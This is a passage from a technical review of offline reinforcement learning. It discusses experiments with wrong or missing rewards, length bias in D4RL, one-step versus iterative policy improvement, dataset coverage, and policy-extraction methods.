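Li and colleagues, who learned of this work only after submitting their own, ran a much larger test. They trained five algorithms: ATAC, IQL, CQL, the Decision Transformer and PSPI, which is similar to ATAC but uses a pessimistic estimate of the policy's absolute return instead of its lead over the behaviour policy. They used 15 D4RL datasets, five for each of the three runners, and 15 datasets from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained about 16,000 agents, about 6,600 of them only to choose settings. Each reported score is the average of ten further training runs, and the final policy from each run was tested for 50 episodes.

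These are some of ATAC's normalized scores:

| Dataset | Behaviour policy | Clone | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
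| walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| halfcheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On hopper-medium, ATAC more than doubled the behaviour policy's score with each of the three wrong rewards, and scored higher with each than with the true reward. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the standard errors are 1.5 points or less. On hopper-medium-replay, ATAC still improved greatly on the data with the wrong rewards, but it scored 24 to 53 points higher with the true one. This fits the prediction that a gain from caution shrinks as the data become more varied.

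PSPI scored similarly, from 88 to 93 on hopper-medium with wrong rewards. IQL and CQL, which are more popular, did worse. IQL scored between 53 and 63 on the same data, close to the clone's score. CQL scored 89.0 with negated rewards but only 36.9 with random ones. On walker2d-medium, it scored only 1 to 15 with any of the wrong rewards.

### Longer runs at the same pace

Li and colleagues also recorded how long each policy kept the hopper upright. The hopper's true reward at each step is 1 point for being upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. A high score can therefore come from lasting longer or from moving faster. Dividing each policy's score by the length of its episodes roughly separates the two. The table gives the average number of steps before a fall (episodes stop at 1,000) and the normalized score per hundred steps.

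| Dataset | Behaviour policy | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper, medium | 457 steps, 9.7 | 808 steps, 10.5 | 1,000 steps, 9.4 | 998 steps, 9.2 |
| hopper, medium-replay | 197 steps, 7.6 | 1,000 steps, 10.2 | 905 steps, 7.3 | 910 steps, 5.3 |
| walker2d, medium | 840 steps, 7.4 | 977 steps, 8.9 | 1,000 steps, 7.7 | 1,000 steps, 7.3 |
| walker2d, medium-replay | 276 steps, 5.4 | 923 steps, 9.3 | 968 steps, 6.9 | 817 steps, 5.2 |

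On the two medium datasets, ATAC trained with wrong rewards earned points at about the same rate as the behaviour policy, and only the true reward raised that rate by much. Almost all of the improvement with wrong rewards came from not falling, which is what the survival instinct would produce.

This also suggests why the policy trained on the true reward scored lower on hopper-medium than the one trained on zeros. It earned about 12% more per step but fell after 808 steps on average, probably because a faster hopper is harder to keep upright. This trade-off would explain, at least on this dataset, a result that the positive-data-bias theorem does not.

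The hopper-random result is less impressive than its score suggests, because the policy evidently learned to stand almost still. With negated rewards, the score rose from 1.2 in the data to 30.5, and the hopper stayed up for 959 steps. D4RL's reference expert earns about 3,230 on hopper, so the bonus for being upright is worth about 3.1 normalized points per hundred steps, and this policy scored 3.2 per hundred. PSPI with negated rewards did the same on hopper-medium-replay, where it scored 31.0 and lasted the full 1,000 steps, with no measurable variation between training runs. Negated rewards penalise forward movement, so standing still is the best policy among those that never fall.

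### Where episode length carries no information

Falling does not end a halfcheetah episode, so every recording lasts 1,000 steps and there is no length bias. On the medium data, ATAC trained with wrong rewards scored within three points of the behaviour policy. On the medium-expert mixture, it scored 41 to 46 with wrong rewards, well below both the behaviour policy and the clone, but 91.5 with the true reward. Both halves of that mixture survive to the end of the episode, so being cautious does not help the learner choose which half to follow.

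On the halfcheetah expert data, however, ATAC scored between 92 and 94 with all four rewards, even though these data also have no length bias. Such scores are what the theory predicts for data from a near-optimal policy. This result is better evidence than the AWR figures that expert data make the reward unnecessary, but it is not evidence of an improvement, because the clone already scored 92.9.

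Not every algorithm was reliable on expert data. On hopper-expert, CQL scored 101.2 with the true reward and 0.7 when the rewards were replaced with zeros. The drop may not be due to the reward alone, because Li and colleagues had also changed the data in another way.

### Removing the falls

For hopper and walker2d, the wrong-reward datasets lacked the final step of each fall, so that lying on the ground would not count as staying inside the data. (Removing only the end-of-episode marker would not have been enough, because D4RL records a meaningless placeholder as the next state after a fall.)

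This made two differences between the runs with true and wrong rewards. Li and colleagues therefore trained the algorithms once more, with the true reward but without the falls. Some of the results, next to those for zero rewards:

| Algorithm and dataset | True reward, falls kept | True reward, falls removed | Zero reward, falls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, hopper random | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 |
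| ATAC, hopper medium-replay | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 |
| ATAC, walker2d medium | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 |
| IQL, hopper expert | 110.3 | 24.3 | 66.7 |
| CQL, hopper medium-replay | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| CQL, walker2d medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Removing the falls barely affected ATAC on the medium and medium-replay data, so its losses on hopper-medium-replay are due to the wrong rewards. CQL failed, with its score on walker2d-medium dropping from 81.4 to 2.1 even with the correct reward, as low as with a reward of zero. Because removing the falls was enough to make CQL fail, its failure under wrong rewards is not evidence that it needs the correct reward. Li and colleagues suspect that training becomes unstable when the data contain no final states, whose fixed values the other estimates would otherwise build on. A version of CQL with the same network design as ATAC also failed on walker2d-medium.

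The control also changes the interpretation of the hopper-random result, because most of the apparent advantage of zero rewards over true rewards disappears when neither dataset contains the falls.

The experiment did not test wrong rewards with the falls left in. Theory suggests that the learner would do badly in that case. If a fall ends the episode, the value from then on is zero, while under negated rewards each further step upright loses about a point or more, so the best plan would be to fall at once. The success with negated rewards thus depends on the removal of the falls by someone who knew that falling was bad. The result is still real, because deleting the last step of a recording gives the learner no information about how to hop, but the claim that the learner had no information about the task is too strong.

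### Settings chosen by the true reward

Li and colleagues also used the true reward to choose settings. For each dataset and each version of the reward, they tried up to four settings of every algorithm except the Decision Transformer and kept the one with the highest true score in the simulator, which someone with no reward could not do.

For ATAC, the setting was $\beta$, chosen from 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, with smaller values bringing the algorithm closer to imitation. With negated rewards, the search chose 0.1 for 11 of the 15 D4RL datasets, including all five for halfcheetah, compared with only four of the 15 with the true reward. The search could therefore reduce the influence of a misleading reward, which makes ATAC look more robust than it would be if $\beta$ had to be guessed.

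Li and colleagues did avoid a simpler source of optimism by measuring the final scores on new training runs. PSPI with random rewards on hopper-medium-expert scored 101.1 in the two runs used for tuning, but averaged 58.8 in the ten new runs. A search based on two runs can easily pick a setting that was merely lucky, so some of the poor results, like some of the good ones, may be due to chance.

### How strong the clone is

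The results of these experiments are surprising largely because they are compared with the clone, which may be a weak baseline. The Decision Transformer provides a check. It contains no pessimism, and with zero rewards its return input is always zero, so it can only imitate. It is then a clone with a different network that sees the last 20 steps instead of just the current state.

| Dataset | Clone | Decision Transformer, zero reward | ATAC, zero reward | ATAC, negated reward |
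|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper, medium | 53.3 | 63.5 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 60.7 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 75.7 | 76.6 | 72.7 |
| walker2d, medium-replay | 19.3 | 53.9 | 67.2 | 42.3 |
| halfcheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 81.1 | 46.4 | 41.0 |

On hopper-medium-replay, this better clone scored 60.7, more than twice the plain clone's score and close to that of ATAC with zero rewards. On walker2d-medium, the better clone and ATAC are practically tied. Most of the gain that pessimism seems to bring on these datasets could therefore come from better imitation. ATAC keeps a lead of about 30 points only on hopper-medium, where the case for the survival instinct is strongest.

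The Decision Transformer's lead over the plain clone may come from the history it sees. In a mixture of good and bad policies, the last 20 steps are some evidence of which policy produced them, so a network that sees those steps can imitate one policy where a plain clone would blend several. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. They note only that the Decision Transformer reacts little to the reward, perhaps because it does not explicitly maximise returns. It scored between 78 and 82 on the halfcheetah mixture with each of the four rewards.

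On the same mixture, CQL scored higher with zero rewards (81.2) than with the true ones (75.2), and scored 42.4 with negated ones. Length bias cannot explain why CQL with zero rewards beat the clone by 13 points. CQL raises the values of recorded actions even when all rewards are zero, so it too may have become a rather good clone.

### Reaching goals with the wrong reward

In Meta-World, a robot arm does tasks such as pressing a button, opening a drawer or inserting a peg. For each of 15 tasks, Li and colleagues generated 110 trajectories with a hand-written program, adding heavy noise to the actions in 100 of them. They tested each policy on 50 goals that were not in the data.

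The simulator normally runs every attempt for 500 steps, successful or not, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such data generally have no positive bias. They created one by ending each attempt when it succeeded and marking the last state as terminal. An unsuccessful attempt simply stopped after 500 steps. As with the falls, the experimenters supplied the distinction between good and bad endings.

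With negated rewards, the learner has to overcome a reward that usually favours failure. Li and colleagues shifted the true rewards to lie between −1 and 0, so the negated rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a failed attempt usually accumulates more of them because it lasts longer. Suppose a failed attempt earns the maximum of 1 at each of its 500 steps. With their discount factor of 0.998, those rewards total about 316. The lowest value the critic may assign to the unrecorded future after the last step is −1,000, which is about −367 when discounted to the start of the attempt. The failed attempt is then worth about −51, while a successful attempt is worth at least 0. Pessimism can therefore outweigh the negated rewards, but only if the critic's value for the unrecorded future is close to −1,000 and its effect propagates back through all 500 steps.

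Some of ATAC's success rates were:

| Task | Clone | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insert a peg | 58% | 82% | 88% | 92% |
| reach a point | 59% | 86% | 81% | 81% |
| push an object | 19% | 48% | 48% | 27% |
| insert by hand | 39% | 80% | 36% | 61% |
| open a drawer | 88% | 72% | 35% | 69% |
| pick from a bin | 72% | 41% | 49% | 37% |

ATAC's average over all 15 tasks changed little with the reward: it was 73% with the true reward, 72% with zeros and 71% with negated rewards. The clone's average was also 71%. ATAC beat the clone on nine tasks and lost on six, both with the true reward and with negated rewards. Over these datasets as a whole, ATAC did not need the true reward to match a clone. The evidence that it can outperform one without the true reward comes from individual tasks, such as inserting the peg.

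Li and colleagues suggest that when ATAC does worse than the clone, the cause is overfitting or the difficulty of propagating values back through long tasks. They do not claim that offline reinforcement learning is the better choice here, since they aimed to study how it responds to wrong rewards.

### Estimates of the data's bias

With a normalized score of 100 as the best return, ATAC's worst wrong-reward results give these estimates of positive data bias:

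$$\frac{100}{100-91.5}\approx 11.8 \quad\text{for hopper-medium,}\qquad \frac{100}{100-48.1}\approx 1.9 \quad\text{for hopper-medium-replay}$$

Calculated the same way, the estimate for the halfcheetah mixture is 1.7. For the hopper and walker2d expert data, the estimate is infinite because ATAC scored above 100 with every wrong reward.

For the same data, the estimate varies widely with the algorithm. For hopper-medium it is 8.6 with PSPI, 2.1 with IQL and 1.6 with CQL. A control experiment by Li and colleagues shows that CQL's estimate is low partly because CQL does poorly when falls are missing from the data.

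The estimate also doesn't measure improvement over the behaviour policy. A low value means that the reward is needed to reach the best return, but a policy trained without it can still be better than the data. On hopper-random, ATAC's worst score with a wrong reward was 18.4, about fifteen times the behaviour policy's, yet the estimated bias is only 1.2 because 18.4 is far from 100.

### Safety without a safety signal

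The theory also implies that a learner trained only on safe states should stay safe. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, in which a simulated point or car pursues a task and incurs a cost when it does something dangerous. They deleted every recorded step with a cost and ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest, without giving the algorithms any cost information. They compared the results with those of the best specialised algorithm for each task, which had the full data and an explicit limit on the cost.

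The results are good for a method that only deletes rows from a dataset. With the limit scaled to 1, ATAC stayed within it on 9 of the 16 tasks and PSPI on 6. The specialised algorithms stayed within it on 7, though they usually earned more reward.

On the four tasks that involve circling, however, ATAC's cost was between 2.8 and 6 times the limit, and PSPI's was similar. The specialised algorithms also exceeded the limit on three of the four, but by less. ATAC also exceeded it on both button tasks for the car and on the harder goal task for the point. Li and colleagues suppose that a safe policy is hard to learn from the circle data. Alternatively, no safe policy may have remained within the filtered data, in which case the theory would give no guarantee.

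These experiments used the true reward, so they do not test the stronger claim that the learner stays safe whatever the rewards. They also included only three training runs per task, and choosing the settings relied on measured costs, which again requires trials in the simulator. Li and colleagues call the results preliminary.

### Datasets on which the reward matters

If an algorithm can score well on a dataset without the reward, a high score there reveals little about how well it maximises returns. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training every new offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as true ones, to measure how much the reward contributes. ATAC scored about 45 points higher with true rewards than with wrong ones on the halfcheetah mixture, but lower with true rewards on hopper-medium.

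The problem is worse for research on learning rewards from people, because the reward is what that research tests. Shin and colleagues dealt with it by screening D4RL. On each of 17 datasets, they compared the result of training with the true reward to the results from zero rewards, constant rewards and a random policy. They defined the loss as the gap between the true-reward result and the best of these three alternatives, divided by the gap between the true-reward result and the worst. In the 2023 version, they kept five datasets on which the loss was about 20% or more: the two mazes, the merging traffic, the random halfcheetah data and one kitchen dataset. The loss was 86% to 87% on the mazes. The other selections are less secure. The loss on the random halfcheetah data is exactly at the threshold, and on the kitchen dataset the rounded returns with true and zero rewards are both 0.3.

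Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead built a new dataset from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated bodies, so that the quality of the learned reward would affect the result. They observe that most papers on learning from preferences offline had tested their methods on D4RL, where even a completely wrong reward can yield a good policy. Their choice of Meta-World is less surprising given that Li and colleagues' results depended on marking success as the end of an attempt.

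On the new data, existing methods failed to learn many of the tasks, even with a large number of comparisons. This suggests that the reward matters there, since a poorly learned reward would not have harmed a learner that didn't need one. Choi and colleagues' method did better on most tasks with a modest number of comparisons. It places each new clip in a ranked list by repeatedly comparing it with the clip in the middle of the remaining range. In a list of 100 clips, this takes about seven comparisons and shows how the new clip ranks against all 100.

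### Missing rewards marked as zero

Outside experiments, rewards are more often missing than wrong. Someone has labelled a small part of the data with rewards, and the rest shows useful behaviour but has no labels. According to Li and colleagues, *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2022) took a simple approach, giving the unlabelled steps the lowest possible reward (zero if rewards are 0 or 1) and training on all the data.

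In a task with a reward only at the goal, most of those zeros are correct. The algorithm can learn how to move around from the unlabelled recordings and where the reward is from the labelled ones, so it can stitch an unlabelled recording to a labelled one that reaches the goal. This change is much milder than the ones Li and colleagues made, which left no correct reward.

The zeros do harm if they fall disproportionately on good actions. Suppose in some state a good action earns 1 and a mediocre one earns 0.5, and each appears ten times in the labelled data. If the unlabelled data add 90 more examples of the good action, all marked with zero, its average drops to 0.1 and the mediocre action looks five times better. If the other action earned 0 instead of 0.5, the same labels would not change the ranking.

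## Whether planning over many steps is needed

A learner with a useful reward can estimate what each action leads to under the behaviour policy, pick the best action in each state, and stop there. It can also go on to estimate what each action leads to under the improved policy, improve that policy, and repeat. Only the repeated version plans over many steps, in the sense that its early choices take better later choices into account.

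### A prize that the behaviour policy usually misses

Suppose a task begins with a choice between two actions. Action b always gives a reward of 2 and ends the task. Action a leads to a second state, where the behaviour policy gets a reward of 10 one time in ten and otherwise gets nothing. If the behaviour policy chooses a and b equally often, its average reward is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.5$.

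One step of improvement uses the behaviour policy's own values. Action a is worth $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ and action b is worth 2, so the new policy chooses b and earns 2. It would also take the prize in the second state, but it never gets there. A second step uses the new policy's values, under which a is worth 10 because the prize would be taken. The next policy therefore chooses a and earns 10.

Because one step of improvement multiplies the rare action's estimated value by 0.1, it misses the prize but is also less affected by errors. Suppose the second state holds no prize, but the network overestimates the rare action there at 10 instead of 0. One step of improvement still chooses b and earns 2, while repeated improvement chooses a and earns nothing. The estimates are the same whether or not the prize is real, so a learner that relies on them enough to find real prizes will also act on false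 ones.

Selective imitation would also reach the real prize, because 5% of the recordings contain it and a policy cloned from those earns 10. It can fail when no recording contains the whole route.

### One step of improvement on D4RL

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested how far a single step goes. Their method first estimates the behaviour policy's action values, using the target

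$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the action that the behaviour policy actually took next. Researchers call this SARSA, after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. It needs no values for untried actions. The method then trains a policy once to choose high-valued actions while staying close to the data.

To isolate the effect of repetition, Brandfonbrener and colleagues used the same code and the same kind of penalty for leaving the data in three versions. One version takes a single step. Another takes several, training the values and the policy to convergence each time. The iterative version alternates between small updates to each, as most offline actor-critic methods do. Some of the normalized scores, averaged over ten training runs, were:

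| Dataset | One step | Several full steps | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| halfcheetah, medium-expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| hopper, medium-expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| halfcheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| hopper, random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

On the medium data, one step scored 8 to 30 points higher than repeated steps. Repetition helped on the random data for halfcheetah and hopper, although all the scores there were low. *You Only Evaluate Once* (Goo and Niekum, 2021) also found that an algorithm with a single round of evaluation was competitive on part of D4RL, and proposed it as a baseline that iterative methods ought to beat.

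Brandfonbrener and colleagues also reported that one-step methods usually beat the best iterative results in Fu and colleagues' original D4RL tests. That comparison is weaker because, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), the older methods' scores came from an earlier version of the environments, which generally gives lower scores. When every method is tested on the newer version, one-step learning averages 76.1 on nine running datasets and CQL, an iterative method, averages 77.6. So a single step does about as well as a good iterative method on these tasks, which is still surprising for something so simple.

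### How repetition magnifies errors

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two reasons why iteration fails. The first is distribution shift. As a policy moves further from the behaviour policy, fewer recorded steps are useful for evaluating it, so its estimated values become less accurate. The second is what they call iterative error exploitation. Each round picks actions whose values are overestimated, and the next round estimates values from the same data, starting from the network that made those errors.

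If the errors $\varepsilon(s,a)$ depend only on the data and not on the policy, the estimated value of a policy splits into two parts:

$$\hat Q^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Errors in the value estimates act as a second reward, and the learner maximises the sum of this and the true reward. Errors tend to be largest where data are sparse, so each improvement moves the policy towards regions where the second reward is larger. A one-step method uses the values of the behaviour policy, which stays where data are dense.

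They tested this account on halfcheetah-medium by training new value networks on separate data from the same behaviour policy. The squared errors of the new networks still tended to grow as the learned policy moved away from the behaviour policy, which is distribution shift. But the new networks did not share the upward bias of the ones used in training, so that bias must come from optimising repeatedly against the same estimates.

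Brandfonbrener and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off in a small grid world with one good state, which had a reward of 1, and many bad states, whose rewards averaged −0.5 but varied widely. With 100 recordings, a few bad states looked good by chance, and later rounds of improvement steered the policy towards them. When the researchers changed the behaviour policy so that it covered the noisy states better but reached the good state less directly, several steps did much better than one. They found a similar shift on halfcheetah by mixing random and medium recordings. Several steps did better on purely random data, but a surprisingly small share of medium recordings put the one-step method ahead.

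### Mazes that require stitching

The running datasets contain many good trajectories, so they are a poor test of planning. Kostrikov and colleagues also compared the methods on AntMaze, where the larger mazes have few or no good trajectories and an agent has to stitch its route together from parts of several trajectories.

Their own method, IQL, can be set anywhere between one step of improvement and full Q-learning. It values a state by an expectile of its recorded actions' values. For a setting $\tau$, the expectile is the number $m$ that minimises the average of

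$$\begin{cases}\tau\,(x-m)^2 & \text{if } x \ge m\\ (1-\tau)\,(x-m)^2 & \text{if } x < m\end{cases}$$

over the values $x$. At $\tau = 0.5$ this is the ordinary mean, and the method reduces to SARSA. As $\tau$ approaches 1, it approaches the highest value among the recorded actions. In the example with the prize, the second state is worth 1 at $\tau = 0.5$, about 2.06 at 0.7 and 5 at 0.9. Action b pays 2, so the learner finds the prize at 0.7 by the narrowest of margins and at 0.9 comfortably. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for the runners and 0.9 for AntMaze, where high settings turned out to be crucial.

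The table gives averages computed from their results. AntMaze scores measure how often the robot reaches the goal.

| Method | Nine running datasets | Two small mazes | Four medium and large mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 51.9 | 50.1 | 0.0 |
| Clone of the best 10% | 74.0 | 56.5 | 5.3 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 56.1 | 0.0 |
| One-step | 76.1 | 62.5 | 0.1 |
| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 75.0 | 3.5 |
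| CQL | 77.6 | 79.0 | 36.4 |
| IQL | 76.9 | 74.9 | 57.1 |

On the runners, copying the best tenth of the data comes within four points of the best method. This strongly supports the view that most of the improvement there comes from selecting the better data. In the larger mazes, copying the best tenth almost always fails, and so does one-step learning, even though it uses a value function.

TD3+BC also improves its policy repeatedly, but it scored only 3.5 on the mazes, so repetition alone was not enough to solve them. Methods that can stitch also don't outperform behaviour cloning on every dataset built for stitching. On the "mixed" kitchen data, behaviour cloning scored 51.5, while CQL and IQL both scored 51.0.

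Kostrikov and colleagues also compared the values learned by one-step evaluation and IQL in a small U-shaped maze. The data held one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones, and a quarter of all moves sent the agent to a random place. Under one-step evaluation, the goal contributed almost nothing to the values of states a short distance away, because random trajectories seldom reach it. The noise in the estimates was larger than that contribution. IQL's values stayed close to the optimal ones all the way back to the start.

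### Where selective imitation does better

*Decision Transformer* (2021), which introduced the return-conditioned method of that name, reports the opposite ranking on some tasks. The method averaged 56.1 over eight medium and medium-replay datasets, compared with 56.7 for a clone of the best 10% of the data and 43.5 for CQL. The version mix-up that Kostrikov and colleagues describe affects this comparison too. For example, CQL's score on hopper-medium-replay is 48.6 in the paper but 95.0 in the later tests.

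Its results on delayed rewards are harder to dismiss. In one experiment the agent received its entire return at the last step instead of a little at each step. CQL's score on hopper-medium-expert fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer scored 107.3, almost exactly what it had scored before. Q-learning has to pass the final reward back through hundreds of updates, but a method that conditions on the return has it available at every step. (The change also makes the last reward depend on the whole run, which a value function of the current state cannot represent.)

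In another task, an agent had to pick up a key, cross an empty room and then open a door. Trained on 10,000 random trajectories, CQL succeeded 13.3% of the time and the Decision Transformer 94.6%. Behaviour cloning on only the successful trajectories reached 95.1%. Some of the random trajectories already completed the whole task, so the learner only had to recognise them.

Filtered cloning did poorly when data were scarce. One test used 1% of the recordings from an agent learning to play Atari games. A policy cloned from the best 10% of that sample scored 2.5 at Pong, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. The Decision Transformer, trained on the whole sample, scored 106.1. It also scored 2.5 when it had no access to earlier steps of the game, so much of its lead came from using those steps.

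### Trajectory quality and coverage

The ranking of methods therefore depends on the data, and *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies this dependence using two measures of a dataset. Trajectory quality is the dataset's average return, scaled between the return of a random policy and that of the best policy found online. Coverage is the number of distinct state-action pairs in the dataset, divided by the number in a dataset of the same size recorded throughout an agent's training.

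The experiments used six small deterministic environments and five ways of collecting data, from random to expert. They produced 150 datasets and 6,750 trained policies from nine algorithms. Behaviour cloning worked well only on high-quality data, where it competed with the best offline methods. Ordinary Q-learning and its variants needed high coverage. Methods that keep the policy close to the data, including CQL, did well if either quality or coverage was high, or if both were moderate.

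Two of the nine algorithms estimate the behaviour policy's values and then pick the best action without constraint. They had the same trouble as Q-learning when coverage was low, and their results varied considerably between environments. The reliability of one-step methods therefore seems to come partly from the constraint, not just from the single step. The evidence comes mainly from tasks with a few discrete actions, and the scores are optimistic because they are for the best policy reached during training.

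*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) reports a similar contrast between deep Q-learning and CQL. Deep Q-learning needed coverage even when the data were rich in rewards, and it improved substantially when the experimenters enforced coverage. CQL learned from good trajectories without the extra coverage and gained little from it.

Coverage can also matter more than quality for a constrained algorithm. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) describes this for job-shop scheduling, where a program assigns operations to machines so that the last one finishes as early as possible. Every recording has the same length, which rules out length bias, and the reward at each step matches the final objective. Here, performance depended on how much of the state-action space the data covered rather than on how good the recorded schedules were.

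### From values to a policy

A learner with accurate values still has to turn them into a policy. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) studied this step separately from value learning. They used methods that learn values first and then extract a policy, and varied the amount of data for each stage independently. If more data for the values raises the score and more data for the policy does not, the values are the limiting factor. They combined three ways of learning values with three ways of extracting a policy across eight environments, in 15,488 training runs.

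One way to extract a policy is weighted cloning, as in AWR and IQL. Another, called DDPG+BC, combines values and cloning as TD3+BC does, training the policy to maximise

$$Q(s,\mu(s)) + \alpha \log \pi(a|s)$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the policy's average action and $a$ is the recorded one. The first term can move the action beyond the recorded ones.

The table gives some of the scores for IQL values, which come from repeated improvement, and SARSA values, which do not. Each score is an average over all the amounts of data tested, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

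| Task | IQL, weighted cloning | IQL, DDPG+BC | SARSA, weighted cloning | SARSA, DDPG+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 94 | 193 |
| cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 78 | 131 |
| walker2d, D4RL | 73 | 81 | 79 | 84 |
| hopper, D4RL | 53 | 52 | 56 | 61 |
| kitchen | 80 | 86 | 79 | 83 |
| large AntMaze | 12 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

On the walker task with exploratory data, changing how the policy was extracted nearly doubled the score, while changing how the values were learned made almost no difference. DDPG+BC did at least as well as weighted cloning in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and value method. The large AntMaze was the main case where how the values were learned mattered more than how the policy was extracted. SARSA scored zero there with every extraction method.

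Park and colleagues suggest two reasons why weighted cloning makes poor use of good values. First, its actions are averages of recorded ones, so if every recorded push had a force between −0.3 and 0.3, it can't learn to push at 0.5, even if the values clearly rise toward 0.5. Second, when the weights are uneven, the network learns mostly from a handful of actions and will overfit to them. For example, an action with weight $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight $e^{2}$.

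Results on diverse, poor data complicate the case for selective imitation. Weighted cloning, which selectively imitates single actions, missed much of the improvement available from such data. One step of policy improvement was enough to achieve it, provided that the policy could move beyond the recorded actions.

The maze result may not extend to tasks where the user can name any goal. In a version of the large AntMaze that allows this, Park and colleagues tested contrastive RL, which estimates how likely the recorded behaviour is to reach a given goal after each action. These are behaviour-policy values, yet with DDPG+BC they scored 58, the same as IQL's values. When any state can be a goal, each recording shows how to reach every place it passed through, which may make repeated improvement less necessary. This version also had more data, so the two mazes are not a controlled comparison.

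### States that the data do not contain

Park and colleagues also examined where trained policies make mistakes. On six D4RL tasks, they measured the squared difference between the actions of IQL policies and those of near-optimal experts on three sets of states: states in the training data, held-out states from the same source, and states the policy reached by itself. They then continued training each policy in the simulator.

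In many of the tasks, performance rose while the errors on the recorded states stayed flat. Only the errors on the policy's own states fell, and they also predicted performance best. Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already learn about as good a policy as the data allow on familiar states, and that the main difficulty is often on unfamiliar ones. The flat errors are weaker evidence for the first conclusion, because training on new states does little to reduce a network's errors on the old ones.

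If new states are the problem, broader data should help even when the extra behaviour is worse. Park and colleagues added different amounts of noise to an expert's actions and trained IQL on the resulting data, in the maze with user-chosen goals and on a robot-hand task. More noise generally gave better policies. They advise collecting varied data around the states that a good policy would visit. This advice assumes that the reward is correct, because varied data can do harm when the reward is wrong.

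They also tried adjusting the policy while it runs. The simpler of their two techniques shifts each action a little in the direction that raises its value:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

This requires no further training, and it outperformed plain IQL on many of the eight tasks, often by a wide margin. The values evidently contained information that the policy had not learned.

### Several small steps in place of a large one

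An intermediate possibility is to keep the same values but move towards better actions in several small steps. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, studied this with TD3+BC. Leaving aside scaling constants, its policy update solves

$$\max_{\mu}\; Q(s,\mu(s)) - \frac{1}{2h}\,\lVert \mu(s)-\nu(s)\rVert^2$$

where $\nu(s)$ is the average recorded action and a larger $h$ lets the policy move further from it. Choi and colleagues divide a total budget $T$ among several policies trained in a chain, each with $h = T/K$ for a chain of $K$. The first stays close to the data, and every later one stays close to its predecessor, a procedure they call re-centring.

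Several small steps can reach points that a single step can't. Suppose the best action is at (0, 0), the policy starts at (1, 1), and the value falls off twice as steeply in the second direction. Two steps of size 1 lead to (1/4, 1/9). A single step must have size 3 to reach 1/4 in the first coordinate, and it ends at (1/4, 1/7), which is further from the best action.

They tested chains of up to four policies on nine running datasets with 18 budgets and four training runs for each combination:

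| Budget $T$ | TD3+BC, mean score | Four steps, mean score |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

Over the two larger ranges together, TD3+BC failed in 53.7% of the combinations of dataset and budget, and the four-step chain failed in 25.0%. A combination counted as a failure if its four runs averaged below 20.

The re-centring itself does not seem to be responsible. In a control experiment, each later policy stayed close to the first policy instead of to its predecessor. Re-centring scored 0.73 points lower than the control on average, with a 95% interval from −10.6 to 8.1. It scored 24.9 points higher on hopper-medium and 32.8 lower on halfcheetah-expert.

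Extra caution is a more likely source of the gain. The first policy in a chain of four has only a quarter of the budget, and the critic computes its targets from that policy's actions. In the middle range, the first policy alone scored 70.4, so it accounts for about 28 of the 38 points by which the chain beat TD3+BC. The later policies added about 9 points, with an interval that includes zero.

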